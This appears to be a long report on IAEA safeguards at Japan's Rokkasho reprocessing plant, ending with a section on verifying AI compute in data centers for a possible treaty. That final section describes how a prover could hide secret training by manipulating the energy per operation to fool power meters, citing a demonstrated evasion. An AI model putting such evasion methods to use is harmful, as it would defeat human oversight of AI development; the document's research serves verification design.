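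The statistical test also depends on knowing how large the measurement errors are. Ehinger and Johnson report that the lack of reliable figures for the operator's errors was a major problem when the IAEA introduced near-real-time accountancy at Tokai. If an operator claimed a monthly standard deviation of 10 kg when the true value was 6.7 kg, the alarm threshold would rise from 11 kg to more than 16 kg. An operator could overstate the error by mistake or to hide a loss. Inspectors at Tokai also found the software hard to use and had to interpret and follow up its results regularly.

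### Closing a balance while the plant is running

At the end of each accounting period, the operator must declare how much plutonium is in the process. For a full physical inventory, JNFL stops feeding in material, clears out the equipment and measures what it recovers. Kuperman and colleagues estimate that this takes about a week at a large facility, including preparation and resolving discrepancies, so JNFL could not do it every week and still run the plant.

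For the checks in between, JNFL follows Tokai's practice of declaring a cutoff time when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can check. JNFL then has to combine figures for that moment. Tank gauges give the volume of solution, samples give its concentration, and the neutron detectors on the glove boxes give the amount of powder. JNFL has to calculate an estimate for equipment that nobody can measure directly.

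Inspectors verify the declaration with the small checks every ten days. Suppose they choose six of 20 tanks at random each time, and JNFL has overstated the plutonium in one tank throughout the month. Each check has a 30% chance of including that tank, and the chance that at least one of three checks includes it is 66%. Sampling 18 tanks at once at the end of the month would raise the chance to 90%. With the same number of samples, the smaller checks are less likely to include the overstated tank, but they may reveal the problem up to 20 days sooner.

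The plutonium in the extraction equipment is among the hardest to account for. Rokkasho uses pulsed columns, tall vessels in which acid and solvent flow past each other while pulses of pressure keep them mixed. The amount of plutonium inside depends on how the column is running. The continuous plutonium evaporator poses the same problem because solution keeps entering and leaving it.

JNFL used its scale models to develop formulas that estimate quantities the operator can't measure directly, using measurements such as flow rates and the concentration in neighboring tanks. Johnson and Ehinger call this work valuable, but they say that plutonium left in piping is harder to estimate and recommend compact plants without unnecessary pipework.

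If a formula is always wrong by the same amount, the error doesn't affect the accounts. Suppose it estimates that the columns and evaporator hold 30 kg of plutonium when they actually hold 27 kg. If the opening and closing inventories are both 3 kg too high, the errors cancel. But if JNFL changes the flow rates and the closing inventory is 1.5 kg too low, 4.5 kg appears to be missing. The scale-model tests are useful mainly because they show how the amount of plutonium in the equipment changes with operating conditions. A model may still behave differently from the full-sized equipment, so the IAEA's guide calls for periodic checks, including cleanouts in which staff measure the material they recover.

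### The limits of frequent checks

The earlier figure of 22 kg for a monthly balance ignored errors in measuring the stock. Suppose the process contains 500 kg of plutonium and each inventory has a random error of 1%, or 5 kg. The standard deviation for a month becomes:

√(6.7² + 5² + 5²) = 9.7 kg

The detectable loss rises to 32 kg. For a ten-day balance, the standard deviation is √(2.2² + 5² + 5²), or 7.4 kg, and the detectable loss is 24 kg. Without the stock error, the detectable loss would be about 7 kg. Closing the accounts more often adds little benefit once the stock error exceeds the flow error.

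Frequent balances also help inspectors distinguish measurement errors from theft. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so if JNFL measures 5 kg too little today, the accounts show a false loss in this period and a false gain in the next. A theft would show up as a loss with no matching gain. With checks every ten days, inspectors can wait for the next result and still reach a conclusion within the month.

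More tests also mean more false alarms. If inspectors ran 36 independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, they would have to set each test's rate at about 0.14%. The detectable loss would then rise from 3.3 standard deviations to about 4.6.

Kuperman and colleagues warn that staff may ignore frequent false alarms or even switch off the system. Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms, and compares safeguards with airport security, where most people tolerate extra checks because missing an attack would be so serious. Accepting more seems reasonable if inspectors can resolve an alarm by repeating a measurement, but not if JNFL has to stop the plant each time.

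### The inspectors' data system

To make frequent checks possible, the IAEA developed the integrated inspector information system for Rokkasho. It brings the inspectors' data and JNFL's declarations together on their central computer. Ehinger and Johnson used the experience of developing it to draw up requirements for such systems:

| Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' instruments and cameras | Measurements, pictures and state-of-health data |
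| JNFL | Accounting figures and their source data, schedules and relevant operating information |
| Safeguards laboratory | Results from inspectors' samples |

Inspectors need JNFL's schedules to judge whether a reading is suspicious. A tank that empties at 2 a.m. is unremarkable if JNFL declared a transfer for that time, but inspectors need an explanation if it declared maintenance.

Suppose JNFL declares that a batch of dissolved fuel contained 33.00 kg of plutonium. The inspectors' gauge recorded 13,190 liters and the laboratory found 2.49 grams of plutonium per liter, which gives 32.84 kg, or 0.16 kg less than declared. If the expected standard deviation of the difference is 0.10 kg, a gap of 0.16 kg is ordinary, and the software can record it without calling an inspector. A gap of 0.50 kg would be five standard deviations and would need investigation.

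Ehinger and Johnson want the software to do most of this comparison automatically as data arrive. It should flag discrepancies, schedule changes and signs of instrument trouble, and notify inspectors when a planned action is complete. Inspectors should then be able to move from a summary to the underlying readings. For example, they could start with an unusual monthly balance, find the batch responsible, and look at the gauge readings and sample results for its tank.

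Ehinger and Johnson say that the inspectors' system should have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant, so that it cannot interfere with operations. All data also need encryption or other protection in transit.

JNFL's accounts office needs immediate access to process data to make prompt declarations. The IAEA's choice of what data to receive can therefore affect the plant's instruments and data lines as well as its accounting software, which helps explain why the IAEA's late start on its system was so costly. Ehinger and Johnson don't estimate the cost of JNFL's changes in either of their reports.

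### The critics' case

*Planning for failure* (2004), a study by the environmental campaign group Greenpeace, concludes that the safeguards planned for Rokkasho could not detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium each year. The press release that announced the study, *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), puts the amount at tens of kilograms. The arithmetic supports this claim for accountancy, since even the favorable assumptions above give a detectable loss of about 53 kg.

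Specialists already knew about the problem. *Needs and obstacles in the international safeguards of large nuclear fuel reprocessing plants*, a study Burton Judson prepared for OTA, identified at least 30 needs and obstacles, along with efforts to deal with them.

CNIC's *Data*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, adds that annual MUFs below 8 kg could total more than 8 kg over several years. It also predicts larger discrepancies at Rokkasho than at Tokai. Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, about a thirtieth of what Rokkasho could separate in a year.

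A discrepancy can remain unresolved for years, as one did at Tokai. According to Lyman, the MUF at a plutonium fuel plant there had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Powder had stuck to equipment in the glove boxes, but the instrument that measured it had an uncertainty of about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was still inside, the measurement could be off by more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes and recover the powder. The operator resisted until an American advocacy group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

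In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the power stations' figures implied. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to hulls and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could determine these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

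The most troubling example comes from Britain's THORP plant. In a 2001 paper, Euratom and the plant's operator, BNFL, described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the input accountability tanks later began to leak, and Lyman reports that nobody noticed for eight months. About 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel escaped, containing some 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities.

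The plant's safeguards department noticed the first sign of trouble, an unusual shipper/receiver difference, in March 2005, but it took another month to confirm the leak. BNFL's review then said the accounting system was meant to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim had been a bluff.

There may be a less damning explanation. If the solution escaped before BNFL measured it in the tank, near-real-time accounts of the later process would not have included it. Only a comparison between the tank measurements and the power stations' less accurate figures would have given any warning. Even so, the leak averaged about 340 liters a day at a point where safeguards depended on accurate measurement.

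Rokkasho compares the volumes each tank sends and receives, which should reveal a leak of this size much sooner. However, Lyman says Euratom apparently had its own access to process data at THORP, and such data helps only if someone compares the readings and acts on the result.

### Confirming operations as declared

According to CNIC, the Japanese government replied that material balances are not the only safeguard. Rokkasho's designers accepted from the start that accountancy could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kg. Ehinger and Johnson describe a program of extra measures to provide assurance of "Operations as Declared", meaning that JNFL runs the plant as it says it does.

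Before the plant was completed, *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* described an approach that combines accountancy with design verification, surveillance and monitoring of operations. For Rokkasho, the IAEA selected extra strategic points throughout the plant where inspectors may use cameras or process monitoring, take random samples, record operating data or visit at short notice. JNFL must quickly provide selected operating records so that inspectors can compare them with what they see.

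Visits and samples are most useful when the operator can't prepare for them. If an inspector asks to sample a tank the same day JNFL declares its contents, JNFL would have little time to replace any substituted solution with the declared one. But Rokkasho's sampling system needs advance planning, which weakens short-notice sampling. Short-notice visits to a control room or an accessible corridor don't have this problem.

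The IAEA's guide also mentions mailbox declarations, in which the operator submits its figures to a secure mailbox before it knows which ones inspectors will check. The operator then can't adjust a figure after learning that an inspector is coming.

Inspectors check samples for neptunium as part of a measure called flowsheet verification. The operator declares the expected ratios of an element to uranium and plutonium at selected points, and inspectors analyze random samples to see whether the ratios match. Johnson and Ehinger reported in 2010 that the IAEA was applying this measure at Rokkasho only to neptunium.

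Random visits may be better than accountancy at detecting slow diversion, because someone who takes a little plutonium at a time has to continue for longer, which gives inspectors more opportunities to notice. Suppose removing plutonium leaves visible signs, such as an unusual valve setting, on 100 days of the year. Ten visits to the right place on randomly chosen days would have a 96% chance of falling on at least one of those days. If the diverter needed only four days, the chance would be 10%.

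Critics doubt that such measures can make up for weak accountancy. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. In its reply to the government, CNIC says that balances remain the core of safeguards, and the IAEA's guide describes accounting the same way. Kuperman and colleagues also object to reducing inspections at declared plants in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of secret ones. They argue that this relies too heavily on the agency's ability to find every hidden facility.

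The extra measures still make diversion harder. To remove purified plutonium solution, someone would have to use a route that inspectors had missed or weren't watching, and get the material past any radiation detectors along it. They would also have to explain or disguise the change in the tank and keep the samples and operating records consistent. Neither these obstacles nor Greenpeace's conclusion about accountancy shows whether the whole system would detect such a theft.

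### Why the gain is hard to quantify

A measurement has a stated uncertainty, which inspectors can put into the formula for a detectable loss. According to the IAEA's guide, monitoring gives a qualitative result, which may have no stated uncertainty. For example, camera footage showing that nobody opened a door makes it less likely that someone removed plutonium through that door, but it cannot reduce the 80 kg standard deviation of a yearly balance.

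The 96% figure for random visits holds only if an inspector who arrives on the right day always recognizes what is wrong. If the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of recognizing it, the chance of detection over ten visits falls to 24%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of recognition, which would depend on the inspector, the place and how well the diverter had hidden the signs.

Several measures used together may not be independent, which is also the problem with combining accountancy and tank monitoring. A diverter who understood the plant might defeat several at once, for instance by falsifying a sensor they all depended on. The diverter would also choose the least protected route, so a high average chance of detection across all routes would give little assurance.

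Realistic trials could provide some of the missing figures. JNFL staff could move a measured amount of solution to another tank without declaring it or telling the inspectors, while a third party kept a sealed record. The solution would stay inside the plant, and the trials would show how often the software and the inspectors noticed. Barnwell's deliberate diversions were an early attempt at something similar, but neither of Ehinger and Johnson's reports describes such trials at Rokkasho.

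## Active testing and the long delay before operation

Rokkasho's safeguards systems have had only one trial with real spent fuel. JNFL began it in March 2006 and processed about as much fuel as the plant is designed to handle in half a year, but has still not formally finished the trial. The plant has since stood idle, while inspectors have maintained a system designed for a busy plant.

### From siting to spent fuel

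The power companies asked Aomori Prefecture to host the plant in July 1984, and the prefecture agreed on April 9, 1985. Asaishi (2026), who leads a group of plaintiffs opposed to the plant, calls the site politically suitable and says the technical justification came later. In this account, the utilities wanted somewhere to send their spent fuel and waste, the government wanted commercial reprocessing, and the region wanted to stop losing people.

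Construction started in 1993 with completion planned for 1997, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). JNFL missed that date and began testing the plant in 2001. It tested with water first, then with progressively more realistic materials, and each change let inspectors check something new:

| Material | Start | What inspectors could begin to check | What remained untested |
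|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2001 | Tank volumes and pressure gauges | Readings in denser liquids |
| Acid and solvent | 2002 | Gauges and flows with process chemicals | Nuclear measurements |
| Uranium | December 2004 | Sampling, uranium analysis and accounts | Plutonium and intense radiation |
| Spent fuel | March 2006 | Plutonium analysis, radiation detectors, software on real transfers | Years at full throughput |

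The order of the tests matters because repairs get harder at each stage. JNFL could still fix the input tank's dip tubes because the tests had not yet reached spent fuel.

### What active testing provided

In the spent-fuel stage, which JNFL calls active testing, the plant processed about 425 tonnes of fuel and recovered about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, or 450 significant quantities. Under JNFL's provisional operating plan of January 2026, the first 70 tonnes of fuel would yield 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, which is almost the same ratio.

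Inspectors needed active testing to calibrate the glove-box detectors with known amounts of plutonium and to work out, with JNFL, the ratios for waste crates. The tests also provided the monitoring software's first data from real transfers of dissolved fuel and plutonium solution. But a tank's pattern in 2007 may differ from its pattern in commercial service. JNFL would have stopped and started equipment and changed flow rates to see how the plant behaved, while the software works best when operators repeat the same procedures.

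Tests with real fuel can also reveal faults that tests with water cannot, such as radiation damaging a camera too quickly or a detector picking up neutrons from the next room.

Ehinger and Johnson report encouraging results on tank volumes and laboratory quality, but these concern individual parts of the system. To judge the whole system, an outsider would need the series of plutonium balances from the tests, their uncertainties, and a record of how inspectors resolved each alarm. Under the usual assumption of a 1% standard deviation, the balance for the whole campaign's 3.6 tonnes would have a standard deviation of 36 kg. A balance close to zero would be reassuring but could not rule out the loss of 8 kg.

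Even a perfect result from active testing would cover only a little over half a year's fuel at the plant's design rate of 800 tonnes a year. JNFL processed that fuel from 2006 to 2008, averaging well under 200 tonnes a year. Inspectors have never had to monitor Rokkasho running at full speed for a whole year.

### The glass melter

The tests stalled at vitrification, the step that turns the most radioactive liquid waste into glass. An electric melter heats the waste with glass beads, and the molten glass drains through a nozzle into steel canisters. When JNFL began using real waste in late 2007, metals such as ruthenium and palladium sank to the bottom of the melter, and the glass did not drain properly.

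Attempts to fix this caused more damage. A stirring rod bent, and a brick fell from the melter's lining. In January 2009, about 150 liters of highly radioactive liquid leaked inside the cell. JNFL did not complete its melter trials until 2013.

The rest of the plant depends on the melter, which is at the end of the process. Reprocessing produces liquid waste continuously, and the tanks for it have limited space. If the melter stops for long, the operator has to stop shearing fuel, and inspectors cannot test their systems on a running plant. Until the waste becomes glass, its small plutonium content also stays in the accounts as a liquid, which is harder to measure.

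### New safety rules and 27 postponements

By the time JNFL had solved the melter problem, the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 had changed the requirements for the whole plant. New safety rules took effect in 2013. JNFL received a permit for its revised plans in 2020, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority has been reviewing the detailed design since 2021.

JAIF attributes much of the delay to this review, which is unprecedented for a fuel-cycle plant and more detailed than the review of a power station. One difficult subject was the ground model, the description of soil and rock that engineers use to calculate how hard an earthquake would shake each building. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), the regulator also worried that JNFL was letting the schedule drive its work.

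The panel's 2023 history links the delays to JNFL itself, noting that most of its senior executives come from shareholding companies, chiefly utilities, and are not necessarily experts in reprocessing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) adds that the utilities' customers pay for the postponements. That presumably weakens the pressure on JNFL to set realistic dates.

JNFL announced the 26th postponement in December 2022, moving completion to the first half of fiscal 2024. In July 2024, according to figures JNFL gave to Aomori Prefecture (2024), construction was about 99% complete and active testing about 96%. A month later, JNFL announced the 27th postponement, to fiscal 2026, which ends on March 31, 2027. The percentages measured progress on the original project and were little help in predicting how long the safety review would take.

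That target was in doubt by spring 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted Aomori's governor as saying in May that completion "will definitely be delayed", while the government's chief spokesperson said the deadline had not changed. JNFL finished its first full explanation of the design on June 8, more than six months behind its own schedule, Kyodo News reported. Two weeks later, Kansai Electric still described the target as unchanged. In July, the governor asked for a new schedule that JNFL could realistically meet, according to Kyodo.

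JNFL then had to turn its explanations into an amended application, and it expected this to take three to four months. By July 28, it had submitted 44 of 56 supporting documents on ground conditions and earthquakes, according to its progress report. It had not yet submitted the document on keeping intruders out. Its timetable for documents and hearings extended into December, and the dates from September onward were provisional.

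Besides getting design approval, JNFL must revise its operating safety rules, pass inspections, hold severe-accident drills, connect new equipment to old and complete other safety work. It has saved some time by arranging to use simulated waste to check the glass melter for leaks, which it can do before the drills end.

On August 6, JNFL told a meeting of officials and utilities that it would report promptly if it had to change the completion schedule. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a September Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news, mentions the repeated postponements but gives no new date. So many steps remained at the end of the summer that a 28th postponement looked very likely.

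JNFL had planned to process solutions and liquid waste in the plant after completion, as a rehearsal before shearing new fuel. It now wants to start before completion, partly to show that the equipment is reliable. If this involves moving solution that contains plutonium, inspectors could again use their software to follow real transfers before any new fuel enters the process.

### Maintaining a system at an idle plant

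Electronics age whether or not the plant is processing fuel. Even with the good reliability assumed earlier, 120 systems running for 20 years would have about 190 failures in total. The agency and its partners can leave some equipment off while there is nothing to measure, but the cameras and detectors monitoring fuel and plutonium already on the site have to stay on.

Old equipment also gets harder to repair when manufacturers stop making the parts, as happened with the feed cell's light bulbs. A new computer may not work with an old instrument or its software, and the IAEA has to check that the replacement still protects the data. The IAEA had already renewed hardware and software for the key tanks by 2014, as Plenteda and colleagues describe.

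The calibrations also go out of date, partly because of radioactive decay. Curium-244, which inspectors use to estimate plutonium in hulls and waste, has a half-life of about 18 years. If the fuel in the active tests contained 300 grams of plutonium for every gram of curium-244, similar fuel stored in the pool for another 18 years would contain nearly 600. Inspectors who applied the old ratio to waste from that fuel would count only about half of its plutonium.

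The delay should not affect the hull counters much, because the laboratory can measure a new ratio when JNFL dissolves the fuel. The waste-crate ratios are a bigger concern because they date from active testing, and JNFL and the inspectors will probably have to redo part of that work.

Some of the plutonium that JNFL recovered in the tests is also decaying into americium. The isotope involved, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years. If it made up a tenth of the 3.6 tonnes in 2007, about 215 kg, or 27 significant quantities, would have decayed by 2026 without anyone removing material. This loss has to be subtracted from the accounts, and a 4% error in the correction would exceed one significant quantity (8 kg). The half-life is well known, so the main uncertainty is how much plutonium-241 was there at the start.

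Inspectors must also keep checking the stored plutonium and the spent fuel in the pool. The stock from active testing is far too large to ignore, even though JNFL reported that no fuel arrived and none was reprocessed from April to July 2024.

When JNFL connects new equipment to old as part of the safety work, it changes the design that inspectors spent years verifying. The inspectors then have to check that each new pipe goes where JNFL says it does, and some connections may be in places they can no longer easily reach.

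People are harder to replace than instruments. An engineer who was 40 when active testing began turns 60 in 2026, and the IAEA's staff turn over even faster. A new inspector can learn the software from old recordings, but not how JNFL's operators behave when a transfer goes wrong. The utilities had about 120 people on loan to JNFL by spring 2026, according to JAIF, and began sending about 30 more in July. Those 30 were to help with the safety application, so they do little to replace the lost safeguards experience.

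All this costs money while the plant produces nothing. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) lists maintenance during the latest postponement among the reasons for a higher estimate of the project's cost by the public body that manages the utilities' reprocessing funds. The estimate covers the whole project, so it does not show how much of the increase was for safeguards.

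### Delays next door at J-MOX

J-MOX, the fuel plant that will use Rokkasho's powder, has also fallen behind. Chew and colleagues report that construction began in October 2010, with completion planned for 2012, and stopped after the Fukushima accident. For most of the next decade, work on the main building hardly went beyond the foundations. Construction of that building resumed in September 2022, but J-MOX was only about 17% complete in July 2024. World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024) gives the new completion target as fiscal 2027.

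The IAEA cannot install its instruments until the Nuclear Regulation Authority approves the relevant parts of the design. The IAEA based its original cost estimate on a 2012 start and has had to adjust it for more than a decade of inflation. It has also assigned extra staff to meet JNFL's official schedule, and will need more money to keep them if that schedule slips again. It cannot safely wait for a firm date, because specialized instruments take years to develop.

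The two schedules also affect how much plutonium inspectors have to safeguard. JNFL plans to recover 0.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027, 1.4 in 2028 and 0.7 in 2029. J-MOX would make its first fuel in fiscal 2030, using 2.0 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Until then, the new plutonium would add to the 3.6 tonnes from active testing, bringing the stock to about 6.3 tonnes, ignoring radioactive decay. Rokkasho would recover another 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2030, so the stock would keep growing even after J-MOX started.

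### Did the delay improve the safeguards?

The delay has arguably helped the plant's monitoring. Since the active tests, the laboratory has joined more comparison exercises, specialists have started reviewing JNFL's measurements, and the IAEA has added backup equipment to the tank monitors. JNFL installed emergency lighting in the feed cells after two blackouts. If the plant had opened in 2009, inspectors would have had to make many of these changes while plutonium was moving through it.

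J-MOX has probably gained more. Its designers had time to improve their instruments and could learn from Rokkasho before the building existed.

But more time helps only with things people can test without running the plant. A laboratory can practice on reference samples, and a technician can check a pressure gauge against a known weight. Nobody can find out from an idle plant whether the software will raise too many alarms during continuous operation, or whether JNFL will declare its inventories on time every month. The evidence on these questions is still nearly two decades old, and the IAEA has since replaced some of the equipment that produced it.

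The delay therefore seems to have done Rokkasho more harm than good. Some of the improvements were valuable, but a few years would have been enough to make most of them. The longer wait has mainly meant replacing equipment before it served its purpose and losing people who had seen the plant run.

Under JNFL's January 2026 plan, the plant would process 70 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027, less than a fifth of what it could process at full rate. The IAEA could treat this slow start as a second round of active testing and check every old calibration against new fuel. But accounting errors grow with throughput. At a 1% standard deviation, the plutonium balance for those 70 tonnes would be uncertain by 6 kg, compared with 32 kg for the 400 tonnes planned in fiscal 2030 and 80 kg by the earlier estimate for a full year at capacity. Even if JNFL meets every date in the plan, inspectors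 will not see a year at 800 tonnes until after fiscal 2030.

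## Measuring computation in a hyperscale data center

No treaty limits AI development yet, and no international agency inspects data centers the way the IAEA inspects Rokkasho. Researchers have begun to design such inspections, and their central idea resembles a material balance. Inspectors would estimate how much computation a data center performed, subtract the work they had checked, and examine the remainder. No published study seems to compare this method with Rokkasho in detail, so most of the parallels are inferences from how each kind of facility works.

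### What an agreement would need to know

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers on specialized chips. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so regulators use the total as a rough sign of risk. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

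A treaty between rivals would need such a check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans any cluster of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Specialists use the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, as a unit for comparing other chips.

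For a declared data center, inspectors would have to establish how many chips it has, how much those chips computed, and whether the declared work accounts for all of that computation. Finding secret data centers is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider it the harder one as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider computation better suited to treaty accounting than training data or researchers, because the chips are specialized and take up a lot of space. A dataset or an algorithm has almost no physical size.

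### A large site in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The next largest were Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824.

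Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s. By that rule, New Carlisle would have the computing power of about a million H100s. Newer chips need less power for the same work. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for one recent liquid-cooled server, which would put the site at nearly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since one recent Nvidia chip does the work of more than two H100s.

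These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies also spread their chips over several sites. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI was approaching 1.44 million chips in total and building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them.

In ordinary training, all the chips working on a model exchange their results over a network after each batch of data, so developers usually put them in one building with very fast links. The network also affects the accounting of computation, because a chip waiting for data uses power and time but computes little.

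### How compute accounting works

Baker and colleagues call the method compute accounting. They call the party whose data center is checked the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic calculation:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it actually achieves.

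The verifier first needs to know how many chips the data center has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count them on site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The verifier also needs the chips' peak speed. It could take the manufacturer's figure, but a manufacturer in the prover's country might be helping the prover. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking a few apart and scanning their circuits.

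Next, the verifier measures how long the chips were active. An electricity meter on the equipment that powers each server can show this. The result is in chip-hours, the unit cloud companies already use to bill customers.

Utilization is much harder to determine. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The "GPU utilization" figure in common monitoring tools does not help much. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that this figure is the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, so a chip could show 100% while working at a third of its peak speed.

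Counters inside the chip give a better estimate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a method that combines the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits with its clock speed. But the prover controls the chips, so the verifier would be in the same position as inspectors relying on JNFL's own gauges. Ansari considers existing counters weak against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone can reach them through the chip's built-in software. A tamper-resistant counter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

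The prover then declares which programs it ran, and the verifier re-runs random samples on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured. The verifier subtracts the work it has checked and examines the remainder. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which they acknowledge is hard.

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of the method:

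| Version | How the verifier measures the total | How declared work reduces it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Counts chip-hours | Converts declared operations into chip-hours at the best realistic utilization | An honest prover may be less efficient |
| Estimate from power | Converts energy into operations | Subtracts declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | Energy per operation varies widely |
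| Match physical patterns | Counts chip-hours | Subtracts hours whose power or data traffic fits checked work | A prover might imitate the pattern in less time |

### What each power meter includes

A few standard meters can measure a whole data center, while measuring each chip separately could mean redesigning the servers and adding thousands of sensors. The cheaper option includes more equipment that does no AI computing, and the verifier has to estimate its consumption and subtract it. Parshall's figures for small clusters of H100s show how much this adds:

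| Where the meter is | What else it includes | Power per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nothing | 0.7 kW (rated) |
| Server | Ordinary processors, memory, fans, power conversion | 1.28 kW (rated), about 1 kW in use |
| Building | Cooling | About 1.6 kW in use |

Parshall allows 60% extra for cooling but gives a range of 30% to 110%. A large purpose-built site probably needs less, but an error in estimating cooling power would still matter. If a building draws 130 megawatts and the verifier attributes 30 to cooling when the cooling system uses only 27, the other 3 megawatts could run about 3,000 H100s.

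The meters are fairly accurate. Parshall lists common accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. At a site whose servers draw 100 megawatts, a 0.5% error is 0.5 megawatts, the power used by about 500 chips.

Meters at several levels can also check one another, because the power entering a branch must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If the main meter shows 100 megawatts and the server meters add up to 97, something between them is using 3 megawatts. On Caltech's campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this kind of check, with data from about 9,000 devices, to locate illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

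An energy balance could therefore reveal hidden chips, as long as all the power passes through a meter. A site with its own power plant needs meters there too, and Baker and colleagues recommend checking for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They also propose a procedure taken directly from the IAEA, in which inspectors would read the instruments on site while the owner watched, so that no sensitive data had to leave. But an energy balance cannot reveal secret work on declared chips, because their power already passes through the meters.

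### From energy to operations

To find such work, the verifier would have to know how much energy each operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, since 8-bit numbers take much less energy to multiply than 32-bit ones. The values being multiplied also mattered, with zeros taking about half as much energy as numbers that make many circuits switch.

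A prover could exploit this by running its declared work on numbers that take little energy to process and using the energy saved for secret work. Its total energy use would match that of running only the declared work on numbers that take more energy.

Two limits apply to the secret work, and the lower one decides how much is possible. Kimpson and colleagues express both as a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared format if it ran at peak speed throughout:

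energy limit = declared fraction × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per secret operation + allowance for idle power

capacity limit = (1 − declared fraction) × (peak speed in the secret format ÷ peak speed in the declared format)

Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation then takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a range of 1.09. A secret 8-bit operation takes as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. Two limits apply to secret operations, both measured as multiples of the chip's 16-bit capacity over the whole period. If declared work uses 42% of that capacity, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, where the 0.26 accounts for uncertainty about idle power. The capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In this worst case, the meter cannot rule out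 16% more secret operations than the chip could perform in the whole period using 16-bit numbers.

That is an upper bound, and perhaps no real program can reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an actual evasion. They matched the energy of honest and cheating runs and hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row here keeps the conditions above it:

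| Added condition | Secret work the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| Verifier has confirmed the number format of declared work | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Secret work resembles one of two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
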